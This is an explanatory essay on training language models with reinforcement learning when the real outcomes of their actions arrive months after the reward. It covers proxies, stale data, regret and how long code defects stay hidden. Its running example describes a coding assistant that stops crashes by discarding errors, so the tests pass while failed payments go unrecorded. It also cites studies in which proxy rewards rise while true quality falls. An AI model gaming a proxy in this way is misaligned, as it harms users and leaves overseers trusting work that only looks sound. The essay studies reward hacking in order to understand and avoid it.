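# Training AI on fast feedback when real outcomes arrive late

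## Why training needs early feedback and consequences come late

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text, to improve its mathematics, programming, conversation and use of software tools.

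Training needs scores quickly because a run goes through hundreds of rounds or more. But many of the effects developers care about, such as whether code keeps working or whether advice was sound, take months or years to appear. So developers reward an earlier signal instead, and the quality of the trained model depends on the quality of that signal.

### One round of training

Engineers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the choice is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The policy is therefore the model's probability distribution over responses, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines it. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and the *reward* is its numerical score.

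In each training step, the model generates rollouts for a batch of prompts, graders score them, and a learning phase changes the model's parameters (*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation*, 2025). The changed model then generates the next step's rollouts. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a run that trained a model to use tools. Each step sampled five rollouts for each of 256 prompts, or 1,280 in all. The software made 80 small parameter changes from those scored rollouts before it sampled new ones. After 500 steps, the run had used 640,000 rollouts.

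A commercial case makes it easier to see how a reward steers behaviour. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

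0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. Nobody has to program that threshold into the model. A policy that maximises this reward will offer a suggestion when the odds are better than one in four and otherwise stay quiet.

The update rests on a result called the policy gradient theorem. Write π(*a*|*s*, θ) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ takes action *a* in situation *s*, *R*(*s*, *a*) for the reward, and *J*(θ) for the average reward. Then

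∇*J*(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(*a*|*s*, θ) · *R*(*s*, *a*) ]

The left side is the direction to move the parameters to increase average reward. The right side is an average over actions the policy took, each weighted by its reward. An action can't be included in that average until its reward is known, and the actions must come from the policy with its current parameters.

Data that meet this last condition are *on-policy*. Once an update changes the parameters, the old rollouts belong to a slightly different model. Their *staleness* is the number of updates since the model produced them. To keep its data fresh, Cursor releases new *checkpoints* (saved versions of the model) of its coding agent, Composer, to users several times a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a full cycle of about five hours. They warn that training on off-policy data would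 make them more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

### Three durations that people confuse

The *loop cadence* is the time from a model's action to the update that uses the action's reward. The *outcome delay* is the time from the action until anyone can observe the consequence that matters. The *delay ratio* is the outcome delay divided by the loop cadence, which is roughly the number of updates the model goes through before an action's outcome can be observed.

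Outcome delay is easy to confuse with how long a task takes a skilled human, or how long an AI agent spends working on it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. (Newer models have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable.) In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects the common reading of these figures as the time a model can work alone, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

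Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, a coding agent, works in each turn, between starting and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The consequences of a code change can take years to appear. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, matched bugs in the Linux operating system to the changes that introduced them, and found an average of 2.1 years between the faulty change and its repair. In August 2006, a small edit that fixed one bug introduced another, which a developer repaired in August 2025. A coding agent could write an edit of that size in ten seconds, and a two-year wait for its consequences would not be unusual.

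Run time affects the loop cadence because a rollout has to finish before anyone can score it. Jackson and colleagues say Composer now gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and they expect feedback to come every few hours or less often as agents take on bigger jobs. That would lower the delay ratio a little, but it hardly matters when outcomes take months to appear. The time a human would need for the task is not part of the ratio. A model that does a week of human work in an hour produces consequences at a much higher rate, but each one takes as long to appear as before.

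### A running example

An imaginary company uses a coding assistant to edit its software. It wants changes that don't cause trouble later, so it counts the defects its engineers trace to each change within 180 days. Whoever fixes a defect records which earlier change introduced it, as many Linux developers do. But the training system has to compute the reward for a change on the day the assistant makes it. The delay ratio is 180 with one update a day, and would be 864 at Composer's pace of one every five hours.

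On the day of the change, the company can see whether it passes the tests, whether the programmer accepts it, whether it is still in the code that evening, and whether the programmer complains. Cursor tracks such measures. In a live comparison of Composer versions, Jackson and colleagues report 2.28% more edits that persist in the codebase and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Any of these signals could serve as a *proxy*, an early measurement that developers use in place of the late outcome.

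Suppose the assistant stops a crash by catching every error and discarding it. The tests pass and the programmer is pleased. In the fourth month, somebody notices that failed payments have been going unrecorded. The change earned a high same-day reward, but the 180-day count includes a serious defect.

The median delay in Qu's data is 0.7 years, so even a 180-day window would have missed more than half of those kernel bugs. The company's "late outcome" is therefore also only a proxy for the full damage, though a far better one than anything it can measure by evening.

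### The argument, step by step

The case for rewarding early signals runs as follows.

1. Reinforcement learning works through many corrections made one after another. This is an empirical claim about how models learn.
2. Each correction needs a reward. This is true by construction, since the reward is a term in the update.
3. Many consequences appear long after the loop has moved on. This is empirical, and it varies a great deal between kinds of work.
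4. Waiting for those consequences would stretch training over decades, so developers reward something earlier. The waiting time is arithmetic. What to do about it is a practical choice.
5. The result then depends on how well the early signal tracks the late outcome. How well it does so is an empirical question for each signal.

The arithmetic is quick to do. The experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) used 800 updates for a model learning mathematics and only 200 for one learning to work in a computer terminal, which is a low count. If each update had to wait 180 days for its rewards, 200 updates would take 36,000 days, or about 99 years, and 800 would take about 394. The 500 steps in *Knowing When to Ask* come to about 246 years. (The waits attach to the steps and not to the 40,000 parameter changes within them, because each batch of rewards serves 80 changes.)

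A company could keep the assistant working every day and train on the outcomes of each day's work as they arrive. After the first 180 days, updates would again be daily, but each would be based on the behaviour of a model 180 updates old, so the training would be far from on-policy.

A more tempting way out is to make fewer, larger corrections: collect an enormous batch of changes, wait once, and learn everything from it. How far this can go depends on whether bigger batches can replace sequential updates, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, examine at Tencent. They draw on an empirical formula from earlier work on large-batch training,

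*K*(*B*) = *K*_min (1 + *B*_crit / *B*)

where *K* is the number of updates a model needs to reach a target, *B* is the number of rollouts per update, and *B*_crit is the batch size at which the model needs twice the minimum number of updates. While *B* is small, doubling it nearly halves the updates. When *B* is very large the fraction vanishes and *K* settles at *K*_min, a floor that more data per update cannot lower. There is an intuitive reason to expect one: after a correction the model behaves differently and makes new mistakes, and the old batch doesn't contain them.

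In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with batches of 64 to 4,096 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. Up to 1,024 prompts, the model learned about as much per rollout from larger batches as from smaller ones, once they had adjusted the learning rate (the size of each parameter change) to match. At 2,048 and 4,096, it learned less per rollout. They caution that this could be partly because they retuned only the learning rate. So there is decent evidence that returns to batch size run out, but much less about the minimum number of updates a given task needs. That minimum would have to be very low for the plan to work. Even if it were 20, a company waiting 180 days for each update would need almost ten years.

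Training on early feedback depends mostly on the link between the early signal and the late outcome. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the assumed link formally. Developers train a model to raise the expected value of a proxy reward, *r*_P, in the hope that the expected value of the true reward, *r*_G, rises with it. On this account, even the rewards that developers call "verifiable" are proxies, because a code reward relies on unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions), which are limited.

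The assumption that early feedback tracks real outcomes can fail. In training on human preferences, a second model usually learns to predict what people would prefer, and its predictions are used as the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how this proxy reward keeps rising as optimisation continues while true quality falls, especially when the second model was trained on few human judgements.

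When consequences are delayed, training can improve a sensible-looking daily score while making the eventual outcome worse. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated produce wholesaler in which a model buys stock every morning for 90 days. Restaurants that receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks, so most of the loss from a poor purchase comes later. Early attempts at training on daily scores for restocking single items raised those scores but lowered 90-day profit. This is one simulator with penalties its designers chose, so the result doesn't establish how often this happens in real businesses.

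### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, put the general point in a form that many people in the field now use. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve, sudoku being the obvious one. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

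- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: a checker can verify any given solution "in a few seconds".
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check correlates as tightly as possible with the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

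Wei's reason for the law is close to the argument above. When the conditions hold, a developer can take many gradient steps (parameter updates), each with a lot of signal, and Wei thinks speed of iteration is why digital technology has advanced so much faster than physical technology. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a similar test for whether a model can "practice" a task. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start, efficient, so that many attempts can happen, and rewardable.

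Wei also gives the extreme example of a new diet. Anyone can propose one in a sentence ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), but it would take years to find out whether it helps a general population.

The "law" is better read as a rule of thumb. Wei supports it by observing that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that those benchmarks are easy to verify. But he says a benchmark lacking the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample mostly excludes hard-to-verify tasks. Nobody has measured the proportionality. The mechanism he gives, many updates with a clear signal in each, is more convincing than the benchmark evidence.

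When an outcome arrives late, it is hard to meet the conditions on both speed and noise. The 180-day defect count takes several million times longer than "a few seconds." The company's test suite might come close to meeting the speed condition, but passing the tests may not correlate with staying free of defects. "Noise" is a slightly misleading word for this problem, because random errors in a score average out over thousands of rollouts, while a test suite that passes the error-swallowing edit will pass it every time. More rollouts then only train the assistant more firmly to write edits like it.

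Wei notes that work done in advance can make a task easier to verify. For example, someone can write an answer key for a mathematics problem, or test cases with good coverage for a programming problem. The company could make something similar from old changes whose 180 days have passed, because it knows both what it could see on the first day and how each change turned out.

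## How fast training loops run and what a late reward costs

The delay ratio depends as much on the speed of the training loop as on the wait for the outcome.

### The speed of each part of the loop

Computing a reward can take seconds, as when a program compares a mathematical answer with the correct one, but finishing a rollout can take far longer. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which means reading the paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours. They considered training on full attempts infeasible, so they stopped every rollout after two hours in the first stage of training, four in the second and six in the third. A second language model then marked the code against a list of criteria.

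Because of the time limit, the reward was an early signal that used the state of the work at two hours as a proxy for its state at twelve. The agent's average score on PaperBench, a benchmark of such tasks, still rose from 55.92 before reinforcement learning to 57.29, 58.65 and then 62.59 after the three stages. Liu and colleagues credit the longer limits, but each stage also added more training, so these scores can't separate the effects of the two.

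Scoring also caused a delay. All the rollouts reached the time limit together, so they went to the judge at once, and the machines that generate rollouts sat idle while it scored them. Liu and colleagues used that time to start the next round's rollouts, and carried unfinished ones forward.

Updates are quick by comparison, at least for small models. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics at ByteDance, testing them every 50 updates. One run with their method reached its best accuracy within the first 300 updates, after 2 hours 54 minutes of logged training time. Updates in that run therefore averaged between 35 seconds and three and a half minutes each.

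When the rewards come from customers, the loop also has to include releasing the new model. In September 2025, Jain reported that rolling out a Tab checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so one cycle would cover roughly 25 to 33 million of them. Composer's cycle takes five hours and has more steps. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from user interactions, turn them into rewards, adjust the model's parameters, and test the updated model for regressions before releasing it.

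The length of a run depends on the slowest of these parts. A hundred consecutive rounds of six-hour rollouts would take 25 days, not counting marking or updates. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that these runs will get longer and that developers will release checkpoints partway through them.

Jain writes that most other providers release a new named model "every few months". This gives only a rough idea of how long a model stays in use, because an old model can stay available after its successor comes out. But it suggests that many outcomes with a 180-day delay will be for a model that already has a successor.

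### Learning from an older policy

The policy gradient theorem requires actions from the current policy. *Importance weighting* is the standard way to use older ones. It multiplies each old sample by the ratio

ρ = π_new(*a*|*s*) / π_old(*a*|*s*)

which is the probability that the current policy would take the action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. The old probability cancels out when we average any quantity *f*(*a*) over the old policy's actions:

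Σ π_old(*a*) · ρ · *f*(*a*) = Σ π_new(*a*) · *f*(*a*)

So the weighted average over old data equals the plain average over new data.

Suppose the coding assistant fixed 20 of every 100 crashes by discarding the error 180 days ago, and today's version does so in 5 of every 100. Each of those 20 old fixes gets a weight of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, and each of the other 80 gets 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The weighted counts are then 5 and 95, which is the mix today's version would produce. To calculate these weights, the company has to store the probability of each action when the assistant takes it and keep it until the outcome arrives.

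The method has two weaknesses. It can't evaluate actions that the old policy never took. If today's version retries failed payments and the old version never did, reweighting the old data can't show whether retrying causes defects. The weights also become extreme for long responses, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the current policy is just 1% more likely to produce each of 1,000 tokens, the weight for the whole response is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000, and a few such samples can dominate a batch.

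Developers therefore usually weight tokens separately and limit the weights. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, generates several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. It clips the token ratios, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by about a fifth. Clipping makes training more stable, but the update no longer corrects exactly for the age of the data.

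### How much staleness training tolerates

Many developers accept some staleness to save money. If the software waits for the slowest rollout before each update, expensive processors sit idle, so asynchronous systems keep generating rollouts while the model trains.

Li, Ling and colleagues varied the maximum allowed staleness. Over the first 400 updates, the model learned more slowly as the limit rose, most clearly at a limit of eight. They also separated the staleness that builds up while the model is writing a response from the staleness that builds up while a finished response waits in a queue. Their method avoids some of the second kind by discarding surplus responses when the queue gets too long. It matched the accuracy of fully synchronous training with 47.1% less processor time.

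*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates made from each set of rollouts rose from 4 to 16. In *GAC* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.8% with fresh data. At a staleness of 16, it finished 4 to 5 percentage points lower with existing corrections for old data, but reached 53.7% with a new correction. At a staleness of 32, uncorrected GRPO collapsed.

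*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports the highest tolerable staleness. Most existing methods failed at a staleness of 12 on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its method stayed stable up to at least 128 and matched training on fresh data.

Some of the damage seems to come from penalising tokens that the current policy has already become unlikely to produce, according to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), which reports that old rollouts still contain a useful signal. This fits with the success of the newer corrections and suggests that the limits above come more from particular algorithms than from old data itself.

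The number of updates also doesn't show how far each update moves the model. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates rollouts. They used GRPO with no extra correction for staleness. Training stayed stable when the product of the two was below a threshold. A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ was stable with a refresh every 8 updates. With a refresh every 16, training collapsed after 160 updates at that rate but was stable at half that rate.

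Some runs that collapsed had first improved on both the training problems and the held-out ones, so a rising score early in a run is weak evidence that its data are fresh enough. Song and colleagues used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and mostly ran each setting once, so the exact threshold won't carry over to other systems.

If their rule held far outside the range they tested, making more updates while waiting for a late reward would gain very little. A pipeline that always ran 180 updates behind would need a learning rate about a twelfth of the one that worked with a refresh every 32 updates, where the average lag was 15.5 updates. Its 180 small steps would move the model about as far as 15 of the larger ones.

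In their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026), the founders of the reinforcement learning company General Reasoning, said that in their experience a lag of up to eight steps is normally fine. At Composer's pace, eight updates take 40 hours and 128 take about 27 days, so a 180-day delay is much longer than any lag in these experiments. A company that updated once a week would be only 26 updates behind when the same outcome arrived, and the best of the new methods might still work at that lag.

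All of this evidence on tolerance comes from fairly short tasks, mostly in mathematics, where correct answers don't change. Tolerance is lower for software with real users, because the situations change as well as the policy.

### Dividing the credit

A late reward also applies to more decisions. In the simplest form of training, one final score multiplies the update for every token in the rollout, including tokens that made no difference.

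Suppose one decision changes the final reward slightly, and each of *n* other decisions adds independent noise of equal size. The variance of the reward then grows in proportion to *n*, and so does the number of rollouts needed to detect the first decision's effect. The agent in KLong averaged 733 turns per task after its initial training on examples. On these assumptions, finding out whether a single turn helped would take several hundred times as many rollouts as in a one-turn task. Real decisions aren't independent, so the multiple is only illustrative.

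Over a 180-day wait, other people's decisions can also affect the outcome. By the time somebody notices the unrecorded payments, other engineers may have edited the same files many times. The imaginary company avoids much of this problem because its engineers trace each defect to the change that introduced it. But tracing doesn't show which decision within the change caused the defect, and many kinds of work have no equivalent way to trace a bad result. If a customer follows an assistant's financial advice and does badly over the next year, it's much harder to tell how much the advice contributed.

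Interconnects describes sparse credit and very stale data as the two bottlenecks for tasks whose feedback takes hours or days, with sparse credit the harder problem. The hopeful view is that outcome rewards worked better than expected in mathematics and code, where many researchers thought models would need a score for every step. The pessimistic view is that nobody knows how to set up rewards that make models much better at long tasks. Interconnects slightly favors the pessimistic view and suggests that developers of long-running agents probably train mostly on shorter component tasks.

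Taylor and Taylor suggest training a *value model*, which predicts the final reward from the state of the work so far. The policy can then learn from the prediction before the task ends, which removes the wait and reduces the noise. But the policy also learns any consistent error in the predictions. For tasks where inference takes weeks, they describe a tradeoff between leaving processors idle and training on biased rewards.

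Ajeya Cotra formalized the problem early, in a 2020 forecast of when AI would match human abilities, known as Bio Anchors. Her *effective horizon length* is roughly how much experience a model needs, on average, before one can tell whether a small change to it made it better or worse. In her forecast, training computation rises in proportion to this length. Other things being equal, a task that gives a useful signal only after an hour of experience would need 3,600 times as much computation as one that gives it after a second.

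Her central estimate fell in the 2050s, which now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes this mostly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was 30% a year, while later measurements gave about 200%. According to the post, the assumption about horizons made little difference, partly because her highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out, leaving the average close to the estimate for a horizon of hours to days. The post also argues that all the horizons look close together on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. This is less convincing, since going from a second to a year covers more than seven of them.

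Either way, the small effect of horizon length on Cotra's forecast is a finding about computation, which a developer can buy more of and run in parallel. Effective horizon length measures how much experience a model has to process, and a simulator might produce a year of it in an afternoon. But outcome delay is calendar time, so the finding is no reason to think that waiting for real outcomes would slow training only slightly.

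### Few corrections, but plenty of labels

A reward can still be useful if it takes longer than hours or days to arrive. The experiments measure staleness by the number of model updates, not by elapsed time, and a developer can slow the updates down.

After the initial wait, a delay doesn't reduce the number of labels a team receives each day. Suppose a team starts 10,000 cases a day and each outcome takes 90 days. It receives no labels for the first 90 days, then 10,000 a day, as many as it would with no delay, while about 900,000 cases are still waiting for outcomes. This may be enough for a team that wants to evaluate an existing model or train another model to predict outcomes.

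The delay limits how many times the team can act, see the result, and adjust. In a year, a five-hour loop allows 1,752 such corrections, while a 90-day loop allows about four.

Suppose the company learns in April that discarding errors hides failed payments, and trains its assistant to stop discarding them. The new version retries failed payments, and in July the company learns that some customers have paid twice. The next version checks for duplicates, and in October the company learns that the check locks a database. Daily updates in between wouldn't have revealed the fault in the latest fix, because they would have used outcomes from versions that predated it.

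Four corrections a year could be plenty for choosing between a few ways of presenting the same advice. But judging by the update counts in published experiments, they are far too few to teach a model a skill through trial and error.

### Regret and a changing product

Theorists have worked out the cost of delay exactly in a simpler setting, where a learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options. They measure it as *regret*: the total reward of the best single option, minus the total reward of the options the learner chose. In symbols,

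*R*_n = max_a Σ *r*_t(*a*) − Σ *r*_t(*a*_t)

where *r*_t(*a*) is the reward of option *a* in round *t*, *a*_t is the learner's choice, and the sums run over *n* rounds. Say the company picks one of ten sets of instructions for its assistant each day. If the best set would have earned 700 points over 1,000 days and the company's choices earned 640, its regret is 60.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems and multiplies it in adversarial ones. In a stochastic problem, each option's results come from a fixed distribution, so instructions that worked in spring work equally well in autumn. In an adversarial problem, the results can change in any way, and any guarantee on regret has to hold in the worst case.

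The stochastic result holds because the learner chooses badly until results start to arrive, and then learns much as it would have without the delay. Joulani and colleagues bound the extra regret by a constant times the largest number of choices awaiting feedback at once. With one choice a day and a 180-day delay, that number is 180, so the company chooses without feedback for about the first half year, but the extra regret does not keep growing after that.

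For adversarial problems, their method runs separate copies of an ordinary learner, and each copy waits for its own feedback before choosing again. A 180-day delay needs 181 copies, each of which learns from only one day in 181. If an ordinary learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the total is

181 × √(*n*/181) = √181 × √*n*

so the guaranteed limit on regret is about 13 times higher than it would be without the delay.

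Later work has improved on this for *bandit* problems, in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. The best adversarial bound in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) is of the order √(*TK*) + √*D*, where *T* is the number of rounds, *K* the number of options and *D* the sum of all the delays. With ten options and a constant 180-round delay, that is about 5 times the bound without delay, ignoring constants. Delay therefore adds a separate term to the bound, as in the stochastic case, but here that term keeps growing with the number of rounds.

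A changing product doesn't quite fit either case, because its code, users and dependencies may stay much the same for months until a change, such as a new payment system, makes old lessons stop applying. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, analyse problems of this kind, where conditions are stable between abrupt changes. The additive penalty from the delay then recurs after every change. If the product changed every two years, a company with a 180-day delay would spend about a quarter of its time waiting for the first results from the current version. If it changed every 180 days, every result would be out of date when it arrived, and the company could learn nothing from late outcomes alone.

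A new version of the assistant is also this kind of change, since instructions that helped the old model may not help the new one. A new model arrives every few months and outcomes take six months, so the company is uncomfortably close to the second situation.

Vernade and colleagues show that early signals can make up for late rewards if the relationship between signal and reward stays the same. In their example, a service recommends books, sees at once whether a customer downloads one, and learns much later whether the customer read it. They assume that the popularity of books keeps changing but that the chance of a customer reading a downloaded book doesn't. Their algorithm therefore uses only recent data to estimate which recommendations lead to downloads, and all past data to estimate how often downloads lead to reading. In the resulting bound, the delay adds one fixed term, however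 often tastes change.

*Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion. If the link between early signal and final result can change arbitrarily, early signals don't improve the achievable regret. If the link is stable, they help whenever the number of distinct signals is smaller than the delay. The company's four same-day signals (tests, acceptance, survival until evening, complaints) have 16 combinations if each is yes or no. With ten options and a delay of 180 rounds, the regret bound falls from √(190*T*) to √(26*T*), a factor of about 2.7.

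Vernade and colleagues' model also assumes that the early signal captures everything about an action that affects the final result. For example, once a customer has downloaded a book, how the service recommended it can't affect the final result. The edit that discards errors breaks this assumption, because its same-day signals look just like those of a sound fix but its final result differs.

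## How long the consequences of code take to appear

A code change first goes through tests and review. Over the following months, another programmer may rewrite it, someone may trace a defect or security hole to it, and it may make the surrounding code harder to change.

### Tests, review and merging

A test suite usually finishes in minutes or hours. If the tests pass, the assistant opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that somebody can review before merging it into the shared code. Review usually takes hours or days, so the test results and the review both arrive while the model is still close to the version that wrote the change.

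Merging is an easy test to pass, though. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which developers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests from Claude Code. Some projects also merge changes that nobody has reviewed. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 open-source repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). When the share of unreviewed merges was 10 percentage points higher, the rate at which later commits (saved changes) changed or deleted agents' lines, relative to the rate for human lines, was about 6% higher. This is only a correlation, and the six project characteristics in the paper's model together explained 6% of the variation between projects.

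### Rewrites and reverts

After code is merged, a company can next observe whether it stays. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025, so every line was tracked for at least five months. By then, developers or agents had changed 28.0% of the lines written by agents and 34.5% of those written by humans. Among the lines that changed, the median time to change was about 40 days.

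Within the same repository, an untouched line written by an agent was 17% less likely to change at any given moment than an untouched line written by a human (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%). The two rates were practically equal in the first 14 days, so a company that checked survival after two weeks would have seen practically no difference. After day 90, the agents' rate was 35% lower.

Some of the difference may be due to timing, because many of the agents' pull requests came later in the year. When Rahman and colleagues compared code from the same repository and month, the rate for developer-supervised assistants was only 4% lower. But few of these groups contained both kinds of code, so the estimate is imprecise.

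The result also depends on whether pull requests or lines are weighted equally. The figures above give each pull request equal weight. If each line has equal weight instead, the difference is no longer statistically significant. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, one human pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The share of human code that has changed is then 91% counted by line but 1% counted by pull request.

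In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such choices matter by running 88 versions of the analysis on the same code. In almost all versions, code from supervised assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks by itself, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 versions showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code when every line was treated as independent, but only 3 did when the analysis accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together.

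A company that rewards survival has to make these choices too, and it should probably count by change, so that one enormous edit doesn't dominate the reward. Code can also survive because nobody has found its faults yet, as the edit that discards errors would for four months. Cursor's measure of edits that persist in the codebase has the same weakness.

A revert, which undoes a change completely, is a clearer sign of trouble, but there may be too few reverts to learn from. Xia and Miller estimated a 42% higher revert rate for agents' lines, but the confidence interval ran from 43% lower to more than three times as high.

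### Tracing a defect to its origin

To measure how long a defect stayed hidden, researchers need to know which change introduced it. Most use a method called SZZ, after its inventors' initials. Sahar, Bangash and colleagues (2022), in *IRJIT*, describe how it works:

1. Find a commit that fixes a defect, by looking for one that refers to an issue the project's tracker lists as fixed.
2. Compare the code before and after the fix to see which lines the fix altered.
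3. Look up which earlier commits introduced or modified those lines. Version-control software has a command for this, called "blame".
4. Flag those earlier commits as the cause, unless they came after somebody had reported the defect.

Suppose an engineer repairs the payment problem in month four by replacing the line that discards errors. SZZ looks up the commit that last changed that line, finds the assistant's edit, and records a delay of four months. But if a colleague had re-indented the file in month three, a simple version of SZZ would wrongly flag the colleague's commit and record a delay of one month.

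*One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Two versions of SZZ flagged different commits for the same vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because one traced the affected lines back through their whole history and the other stopped at the previous revision. SZZ also has trouble when a fix only adds code, such as a missing check, because there is no old line to trace.

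Rahman and colleagues collect several measurements of these errors from earlier research. Switching the algorithm that compares two versions of a file changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. Refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, make up 6.5% of the lines that SZZ flags. SZZ's input is also unreliable, since 33.8% of bug reports in five projects were misclassified.

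Errors like these matter less when averaging over thousands of changes than when rewarding a single change. The imaginary company avoids many of them because its engineers record the cause of each defect, but some projects, such as OpenSSL, don't. Whether developers record causes can make a large difference to which commits are blamed. For 648 fixes to Linux vulnerabilities, Tran and colleagues found 156 blamed commits from the developers' own references, and adding those flagged by the original SZZ raised the total to 316.

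### How long defects stay hidden

Researchers who predict software defects use the term *verification latency* for the wait to learn whether a code change introduced a defect. Cabral, Minku and colleagues (2019), in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, measured it in ten open-source projects with about 198,000 commits in total. They used the SZZ algorithm to find the changes that introduced defects, then counted the days until somebody had reported and fixed each defect.

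| Project | Share of changes that introduced a defect | Median delay (days) | Three quarters found within (days) | Longest delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 23% | 15 | 139.5 | 2,078 |
| Camel | 20% | 29 | 266 | 3,346 |
| Fabric8 | 20% | 40 | 153.5 | 1,110 |
| Broadleaf | 17% | 43 | 285.5 | 2,906 |
| Nova | 25% | 97 | 268 | 2,355 |
| Neutron | 24% | 103 | 272 | 2,079 |
| NPM | 18% | 113 | 363.5 | 2,379 |
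| JGroups | 17% | 117 | 592 | 3,821 |
| Tomcat | 28% | 201 | 871 | 4,210 |
| Spring Integration | 27% | 416.5 | 1,030 | 3,542 |

The shortest delay in every project was one day, and the longest delay in any project was about 11.5 years, in Tomcat. Cabral and colleagues describe the median delay as below or close to 90 days in eight of the ten projects, which is slightly generous because four of those eight medians are between 97 and 117 days.

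In eight of the ten projects, more than a quarter of the defects took longer than the imaginary company's 180 days to find, and in Tomcat and Spring Integration more than half did. The true delays are probably longer, because the data end around the beginning of 2018 and leave out every defect that nobody had found by then, and those are disproportionately the ones that take long to find.

### Presuming that a change is clean

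No test can prove that a change is free of defects, so at some point the company has to presume that it is. Cabral and colleagues set a *waiting time*. They label a change defective as soon as somebody finds a defect in it, and clean if the waiting time ends first. If a defect turns up later, they correct the label and train their predictor on the example again.

They suggest waiting 90 days. A longer wait would make more of the labels correct, but the labels would also be older, and the kinds of change that cause defects vary over a project's life. They cite earlier research that, for this reason, recommended training on only the last 90 days of changes.

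Suppose the company's assistant makes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective, and the median discovery delay is 90 days. On day 90, the company knows about 50 defects and labels the other 950 changes clean. Only about 50 of those labels, or 5.3%, are wrong, but the assistant is rewarded for half of its defective changes as if they were good.

The projects in the table had higher defect rates than this. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were defective, 100 of the 900 clean labels, or 11%, would be wrong. Waiting longer reduces these errors only slowly. With the delays in Nova, the company would have to wait 268 days to find three quarters of the defects, and it would still have rewarded the remaining quarter.

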